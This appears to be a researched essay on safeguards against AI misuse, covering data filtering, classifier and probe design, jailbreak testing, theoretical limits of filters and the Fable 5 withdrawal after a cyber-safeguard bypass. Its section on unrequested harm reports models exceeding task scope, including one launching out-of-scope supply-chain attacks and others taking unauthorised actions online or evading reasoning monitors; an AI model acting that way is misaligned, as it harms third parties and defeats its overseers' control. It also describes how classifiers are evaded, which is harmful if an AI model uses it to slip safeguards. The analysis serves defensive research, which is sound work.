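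Ten thousand steps is far more than the six that removed most of Llama-2's refusals, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing time. They read the experiment as showing that this much training recovers the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They hope that the data will be the obstacle, since the test questions and texts they used had cost their makers over $200,000. That hope is reasonable for secret or unwritten expertise but weaker for published papers. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how much work an attacker would need to do to make a collection of texts effective.

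Even careful filtering leaves a gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in its context. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that if an attacker can already find the right paper, the model's help in reading it may add little. But they were writing about small models that answer exam questions, and a highly capable model may be a great help to a reader who only half understands the paper.

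Another gap is behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Other teams had filtered toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but fails for general dispositions such as rudeness or a readiness to comply. A model can write abuse or agree to help a fraudster without having been trained on any particular set of texts. Filtering also doesn't suit hacking, because the dangerous knowledge is largely the same as ordinary programming knowledge.

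*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) refines data filtering by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It reports that this loses less of the useful ability for the same reduction in unwanted ability. The effect grows with model size, and the paper reports resistance to adversarial fine-tuning. The method's main weakness remains, however, because the classifier selects tokens by subject and so removes knowledge related to a danger, which is broader than the dangerous ability itself.

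Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in open-weight models trained on protein sequences, where it is the usual safeguard. They trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. One test compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 across the filtered models. For other proteins, it rose by almost exactly the same amount in both. Filtering was therefore selective, and it reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models.

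The loss was also uneven. Retroviruses accounted for most of it, while the correlation for the family that includes influenza fell by just 0.018. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the largest model's lost performance for $47 to $79. That was three to six times the cost for the second-largest model, which had almost a fifth as many parameters. Much of the increase may only reflect the higher cost of each step on a larger model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a separate collaboration that likewise found that common techniques can recover harmful knowledge from filtered biological models.

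### Whether a remaining behaviour can always be brought out

A mathematical result seems to set a limit to all training that suppresses a behaviour without removing it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Wies and colleagues argue that if a model retains any tendency to behave in some way, then a prompt exists that brings the behaviour out. They treat the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture,

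$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. But every piece of text $s$ that the model reads shifts the balance between the parts, by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose that each sentence of a suitable prompt multiplies the ratio by $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how easily one can tell the two parts from each other. The bad part then outweighs the good one after

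$$n > \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

sentences. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha$ at one in a million, 14 sentences are enough. If better training makes $\alpha$ a million times smaller again, the number only rises to 28. This simplified version shows why the result worries people: the necessary length grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so even enormous improvements in training buy little.

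The theorem assumes that a model behaves like a mixture of a good and a bad part, which it reweights as it reads. A real model need not behave this way. The theorem also requires the bad part to behave badly in a consistent and recognisable way. Giving bad sentences some probability is not enough, since every language model gives every sentence some probability. If training could make the two parts harder to tell apart, $\beta$ would fall and the prompt would have to be longer, perhaps longer than the model can read. If training could remove the bad part altogether, $\alpha$ would be zero and the theorem would not apply. This is the aim of filtering, at least for knowledge.

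The theorem also proves only that a prompt exists, not how much work it takes to find one. It covers the model alone, whereas a provider can also limit the length of prompts or run a classifier that blocks the reply. The result is therefore evidence against perfect safety through training, which few people expect, and much weaker evidence against training that makes attacks harder. The theorem does not cover fine-tuning, where the evidence against current methods is stronger.

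### Harm that no user requested

The arguments so far concern people who misuse a model, but deeper training might also be necessary because of what models do by themselves. Vetting and account bans are aimed at harmful customers, so they don't help when the customer is honest and the model does something harmful that nobody wanted.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a case of this in September 2026. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in a simulated environment, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the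 permitted scope more clearly. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval.

The rates may not carry over to real use. AISI says its main limitation is that a model may act differently when it notices signs of a simulation. In OpenAI's own tests the order was reversed, with Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. But unrequested actions have also occurred outside simulations. When AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two.

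These cases count more against safeguards that vet customers than against those that check outputs, because a classifier can block an attack no matter who thought of it. AISI says that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block what Astra did, but that isolation and monitoring may also be necessary and could both become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI has found that models of Astra's class can evade its monitoring of their written reasoning, mostly in tests where OpenAI had told them to try.

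The case for better training is stronger here than for misuse because it would address the cause, and a model that stays within its task does not need to be stopped. But there is less evidence that anyone knows how to do it, since the methods described above were not designed for this problem. Recovery examples and TAR teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and these tests contained none. Filtering, if O'Brien and colleagues are right, does little about dispositions.

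### What would show that depth is attainable

For hosted models, a convincing result would be fairly modest. A current large model would have to keep refusing when skilled outsiders try new jailbreaks, and after customers fine-tune it on data they choose, without becoming noticeably less useful. The experiments by Qi and colleagues come close to parts of this, but they used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, and attacks that the researchers selected themselves.

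For open-weight models the test is harder. Independent teams would need the full weights, would need to choose their attacks after learning how the defence works, and would have to gather their own data, so that the result includes the data-gathering cost that O'Brien and colleagues rely on as a barrier. The test would show that depth is attainable if restoring a dangerous ability cost about as much as getting it another way, such as from an unprotected model of similar strength. The best published figures for the cost of restoring one, counting only computing time, are below $100. If a few hundred freely available papers were enough to restore the missing knowledge in a large filtered model, there would also be no reason to hope that the need for data will be the obstacle.

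## How output classifiers work and what they cost

A provider can add a classifier without retraining the main model, but the classifier has to check every conversation, including the millions that are harmless. Much of the research published since 2025 aims to reduce the extra computation this requires and the number of harmless requests the classifier blocks.

### From written rules to a threshold

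Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of how to build an output classifier. Its method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what is allowed and what is not. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and common medications, and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of allowed topics, the classifier blocks too many harmless requests.

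The training examples are synthetic. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and use a model to generate further attacks. They also add harmless requests collected from contractors.

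A classifier can do well in training by reacting to certain words, even though harmful and harmless requests often share a vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier from Astroware AI, built on Anthropic's method, that addresses this problem. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful one is paired with a harmless one that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose.

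Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models, fine-tuned for this one task. The input classifier judges the request. The output classifier has a harder job, because users expect to see a reply while the model is still writing it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Let $t_{1:k}$ be the first $k$ tokens of a reply with $T$ tokens, and let $y$ be 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if not. Training minimises

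$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})\big) + \lambda L_{\text{next}},$$

where BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is small when the predicted probability agrees with $y$, and $L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from an ordinary language model. At first $p$ is simply the score at the current token. During training it gradually becomes the highest score so far, since this matches how the service uses it: once one score exceeds the threshold, the service cuts off the reply and cannot take that decision back.

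A lower threshold blocks more attackers, but also more legitimate users, such as chemistry students. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One of these limits allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the rate of wrongful refusals in longer conversations from a public collection of chats.

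The system also has to stop a reply once the classifier flags it. During Anthropic's tests, a software fault let people receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, and one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on that fault.

### Two versions with different results

The 2025 results are easy to misread, because the impressive test and the low cost belong to different versions of the system.

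Anthropic tested an early prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though nine answered more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all attempts. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far from usable.

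A later version of the system covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, these classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Running the model with classifiers took 23.7% more computation. The paper reports only automated tests of this version.

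The paper also shows how much the classifiers add to safety training. On a sample of the prompts that people had used against the prototype, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with an added input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The two classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that had got past the training. This share is the quantity $e$ in the formula for combined layers. The 86% and 4.4% from the automated test give about 95%. Even the model with no safety training had a low rate because the attackers had designed the sampled prompts to get past the classifiers, often by changing the question so much that the answer contained little of use.

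In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions on chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. In the last two days, four people became the first to get answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that participants had an automatic grader to tell them how they were doing, and that the company did not update the classifiers during the week, two advantages a real attacker would not have.

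The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic counted only a universal jailbreak as a success, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reason that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs reliable help with most of them. Someone with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten answers in 0.6% of cases. This supports counting only universal jailbreaks when the concern is novices, but someone who already knows nine of the steps needs only one answer.

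### Cheap filters and probes

Further testing at Anthropic found attacks that the two classifiers missed because each saw only half of the exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The exchange classifier took 50% more computation, though, because a larger model had to read every reply.

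Providers can save most of this computation by letting a cheap filter read everything and pass only doubtful cases to a stronger classifier. If the filter costs $C_1$ per conversation, the stronger classifier $C_2$, and the filter passes on a fraction $f$ of the traffic, then the average cost is

$$C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

In the first version of this design, the filter was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the stronger classifier and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. Together, they used on average $\tfrac13 + 0.1 \approx 0.43$ of the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on everything. The filter accounted for 77% of that, so the largest remaining saving was to reduce the filter's compute.

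A probe is a filter that needs very little extra computation because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed. These numbers, called activations, are produced for each token and represent information about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

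Training a probe to follow a reply token by token is less simple. The label applies to the whole exchange, but a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences, and the same sentences may begin a harmless reply. Standard training would push the score for such a beginning towards 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$ at token $t$, and weight the training error at each token by

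$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

During training, tokens that the probe considers harmless get little weight, so it can give the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange a low score without penalty. If it confidently flags a token in a harmless exchange, that token gets a large weight, and training corrects the probe strongly. In a test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the resulting probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

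Anthropic had first tried the idea on older models. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them about biological weapons. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked better, slightly outperforming a separate classifier that would have added 25% to the computation. As filters in front of a large classifier, both methods reduced the computation used for classification more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some of the computation figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' designs secret.

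Google has a similar system for cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that simple probes fail on very long prompts. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of the attacks in prompts that were mostly code, because one harmful request hardly changes an average over so many tokens. The design they selected, which averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, missed 3.0%.

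Kramár and colleagues compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, compared with 0.3% for Flash, and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. On an overall measure that weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, the probe had an error of 2.64% and Flash 2.04%, but the probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper. The best results came from using the probe alone when its score was very high or very low and sending the rest to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

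Google now uses such probes in Gemini. The study covers only requests, not replies, and its results are much worse for disguised attacks. When another model had rewritten the harmful requests, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Anthropic's final design puts a probe in front of a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and, for the cases the probe passes on, combines both scores. The probe costs practically nothing and passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, so the average cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which is the eightfold saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. They compared four systems:

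| System | Computation (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small model as filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe as filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. If the older system increased the computation needed to run a model by about 25%, the new one increases it by about 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but when they measured the older design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%.

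The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7, and the probability of finding one or none by chance would be roughly 12%, assuming attempts are independent. Attacks that work may also be less useful to the attacker. Two kinds that fooled the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%.

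An attacker can bypass the stronger classifier in a two-stage design by getting the lightweight first filter to classify a request as harmless. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version that used a small model as its filter, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

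$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}900} \approx \frac{95}{10{,}095} \approx 0.9\%.$$

A better detection rate barely helps, because even a classifier that caught all 100 would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

Suppose a stronger classifier checks the 10,095 flagged conversations, confirming 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 47% are real. The result depends heavily on whether the two classifiers make the same mistakes. If the second wrongly confirmed only 0.1%, its rate on ordinary traffic, there would be 10 false alarms, and 90% of alarms would be real. If the same words misled both classifiers and the second wrongly confirmed 10%, there would be 1,000 false alarms, and only 8% of alarms would be real. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the scores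 of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a separate classifier.

The second check also misses five of the 95 harmful conversations. A provider can compensate by lowering the first filter's threshold, because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computation. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second check, or 550,000 conversations in this example, and the system refuses about 5,000 of them. Even if those included all 100 harmful conversations, only 2% of the refusals would be justified.

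Whether that is acceptable depends on what the provider does after an alarm. If 4,900 people each lose one answer, a provider may well accept it, but the alarms would be a poor basis for closing 5,000 accounts. Under Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan, experts would read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, or 10,000 exchanges for every 10 million.

Published false-positive rates also depend on the test material. Astroware reports rates of 3.5% and 4.3% for the two sizes of HaloGuard on seven public benchmarks. At 4%, a classifier would flag 400,000 of 10 million harmless conversations. The rate in use would probably be lower, because safety benchmarks contain far more borderline requests than ordinary traffic does.

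### What users of Fable 5 paid

An average rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. For example, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. If a jailbreak gets a request slightly past the classifier, the request will probably still fall within this margin, where an answer does little damage. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

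Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower. But the fallbacks are concentrated among people who work in the blocked fields. The security firm CovertSwarm complained in *Claude Fable 5* that for anyone doing security work, "that 5% is the job". According to an article on longform.social, when Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, first tested Fable, it sent his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. These are individual reports, but they fit Anthropic's description of the classifiers as blocking ambiguous security work as well as clear attacks.

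Before Fable returned on July 1 from its temporary withdrawal, Anthropic added a classifier against a newly reported jailbreak. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which affected programmers whose work had nothing to do with security.

The near-total block on biology at launch also caught everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic chose the block rather than delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, explains how the company later rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If so, at least that share of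 the earlier fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer.

The announcement doesn't give the number of fallbacks before or after the change, or the rate of missed harmful requests. It says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on research questions that are harmful or dual-use, meaning they could serve good or bad purposes. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

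ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's claim that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September, produce 60% fewer false positives than before. Security analysts would still face two of every five earlier mistaken interruptions. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, and it says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

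## How well classifiers have held against attackers

Fable's classifiers have a wide safety margin, which causes false positives. The margin is meant to make people who deliberately try to get past the classifiers fail, or at least take so long that they give up or lose their accounts. Neither Anthropic nor the outside experts who test its models expect classifiers to stop everyone, so the dispute is mainly about how useful a delay is.

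### What outside testers have found

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a whole class of harmful requests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute found one for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

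The effort attackers needed rose sharply, however. In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness. In another, on a system released six months later, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak and took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice to take far longer. But the comparison covers only two systems, and even the longer attack took only about one working day. The tests also measured how often the model complied, not whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

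Safeguards protect better against biological misuse than against most other harms. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, reports that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found large differences between providers, whose latest models took his team between about 30 minutes and about five hours to jailbreak. The institute attributes such gaps mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences and which products it applies them to. Subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to defend, because a strict classifier inconveniences fewer people there.

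More capable models are not automatically more resistant to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). Providers therefore have to build this resistance deliberately, and do so again as their models improve.

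Public bounties suggest that the best systems have become harder to break since 2025. Anthropic's February 2025 public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. For Fable 5, Anthropic told ITPro that a bounty produced none in over 1,000 hours and that outside specialists then failed too. The US government and the UK institute also took part in pre-launch testing, which Anthropic says took thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the launch. This differs markedly from the institute's record up to 2025, but Anthropic is reporting on its own product and expects that someone will eventually find one.

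A fruitless search of 1,000 hours also proves less than it seems to. If testers come across universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

$$e^{-rT}.$$

This falls below 5% only when $rT$ exceeds 3. With $T = 1{,}000$, the result is still compatible with one universal jailbreak per 333 hours of work. 1,000 hours split among many people who each start afresh are probably worth less than 1,000 hours from one team that builds on its own results.

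Google's published results are less encouraging, since the probes that Kramár and colleagues built did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

### Why a filter must miss something

Two theoretical papers give reasons to expect this record. In *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?*, David Glukhov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that judges what a model's output means. No such filter can be right about every output, because some outputs are computer programs and no algorithm can determine what every possible program will do. They add that someone with enough knowledge can assemble a forbidden result from individually permissible answers, so judging every answer correctly would still not be enough. They conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where nobody expects a perfect detector.

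The first argument sets a very high standard, since antivirus software faces the same mathematical obstacle and is still useful. A provider can also block whatever its filter cannot interpret, though this causes false positives. The second argument is more practical because it holds for ordinary text.

Sarah Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, make a more specific claim about filters that check requests. They prove, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that there can be language models for which people can easily construct harmful requests that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. In symbols, every efficient filter $F$ satisfies

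$$\big|\Pr[F \text{ blocks a harmful request}] - \Pr[F \text{ blocks a harmless one}]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for these two kinds of request, where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. So a filter that blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests blocks practically no more than 0.1% of the harmful ones. The result depends on a difference in resources: the main model can do more computation than the filter, and so can act on a request whose meaning the filter has no time to work out. Ball and colleagues also identify a setting in which filtering the output is infeasible, and they conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

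The proof shows that such models can exist, but it does not show that Claude or Gemini is one. It also covers only filters that cannot see the model's internal workings. The probes that Anthropic and Google use read the model's own activations, so they benefit from some of the computation that an outside filter would lack. The proof does not rule out that a probe will find what it needs in those activations, though no theorem guarantees it. A provider could also use a classifier as capable as the main model, but that might roughly double the computation.

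Those who favour external safeguards can accept both papers, since their case rests on slowing attackers down. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable systems delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Defenders can use this "adaptation buffer" to fix software, strengthen institutions and write rules. The buffer lasts only until an unprotected model has the same ability, because attackers can then use that model instead of jailbreaking the protected one. The institute estimated that freely available models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

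### From hours of work to an estimate of risk

A figure such as seven hours is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many attackers it would stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2025), describes one way to make that estimate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the paper, a hypothetical developer hires people to attack its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It then uses a mathematical model of misuse to estimate how far that effort would discourage real attackers. The developer keeps updating the estimate while the system is in use, so that it can respond quickly if the risk rises.

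Bans add to the effort. Suppose that a jailbreak takes 40 hours to develop and that half of all attempts end in a ban. An attacker then needs two attempts on average, and the expected cost is

$$\frac{40}{1-0.5} = 80 \text{ hours}.$$

This assumes that every attempt takes the full 40 hours and that the attacker starts from nothing after a ban. If bans come halfway through an attempt on average, the expected time is 60 hours. If bans come only at the end, but the attacker remembers what worked and needs just 10 hours for each later attempt, the expected time is 50 hours. A ban therefore delays the attacker by the time it takes to repeat the lost work.

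The next step is to convert hours into harm. Suppose that $N$ people a year attempt some kind of attack, that each would succeed with probability $p_0$ without the model and $p_1$ with its full help, and that a share $s$ of them persist until they get past the safeguards. In a simplified version of the calculation, the number of additional successful attacks per year is

$$N\,(p_1 - p_0)\,s.$$

As an invented example, suppose 100 people attempt an attack each year and an unguarded model raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 5%. The model then adds four successful attacks a year. Now suppose getting past the safeguards takes each attacker 80 hours, and the time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution. If the average is 40 hours, $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of attackers would spend 80, and the model adds about half an attack a year. If the average is 400 hours,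 82% would, and the model adds 3.3.

The same safeguard thus removes most of the risk from impatient amateurs but little from a patient group. How much risk it removes depends as much on the patience of real attackers as on the 80 hours, and testing can measure only the 80 hours. Developers have to estimate patience from police records, past attacks or expert opinion.

The calculation also assumes that every attacker has to find their own jailbreak. If someone publishes one and 1,000 people use it, the 80 hours average less than five minutes per person. From then on, the protection depends on how soon the provider notices the jailbreak and blocks it.

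### When two layers fail together

Suppose that each of two layers of safeguards misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1%, of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. For anything in between, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two layers' failures. The share that gets through is then

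$$0.01 + 0.09\rho.$$

Even a fairly low correlation of 0.3 lets 3.7% through, nearly four times as much as independence would.

Attackers increase the correlation between the layers' failures, because they keep changing an attack until it gets past every layer. Several of the companies the UK institute tested had added layers of safeguards, yet its universal jailbreaks still obtained answers nearly as good as an unguarded model's. All the layers that could have stopped those answers must therefore have failed on the same requests.

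Repeated attempts are a further problem. If 1% of attempts get through, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that each blocked attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%.$$

Classifiers and bans accordingly do more together than either does alone, as long as the attacker cannot simply open another account and try again.

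### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 a report of a single bypass led to the withdrawal of two of the most capable models on the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models, then found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

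On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express concern, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing an unspecified national security threat. A letter at 5:21 p.m. imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

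Officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). They also blamed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the government had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). An unnamed official quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official said the company's reaction had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

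Two further claims would strengthen the government's case, but the public evidence for both is thin. We Got This Covered, an entertainment news site, cites a White House official who said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. A Semafor story, summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

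Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. It told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the launch. In a statement on the day of the order, it said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with a flaw of this kind, no leading developer could release anything. The UK institute's results support the premise that all leading models have such flaws, since its testers had found far broader jailbreaks in every system they tried.

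Over the next two weeks, Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of which it considers less capable than Fable, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic asked eight models besides Fable to demonstrate the exploit, and all of them could, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

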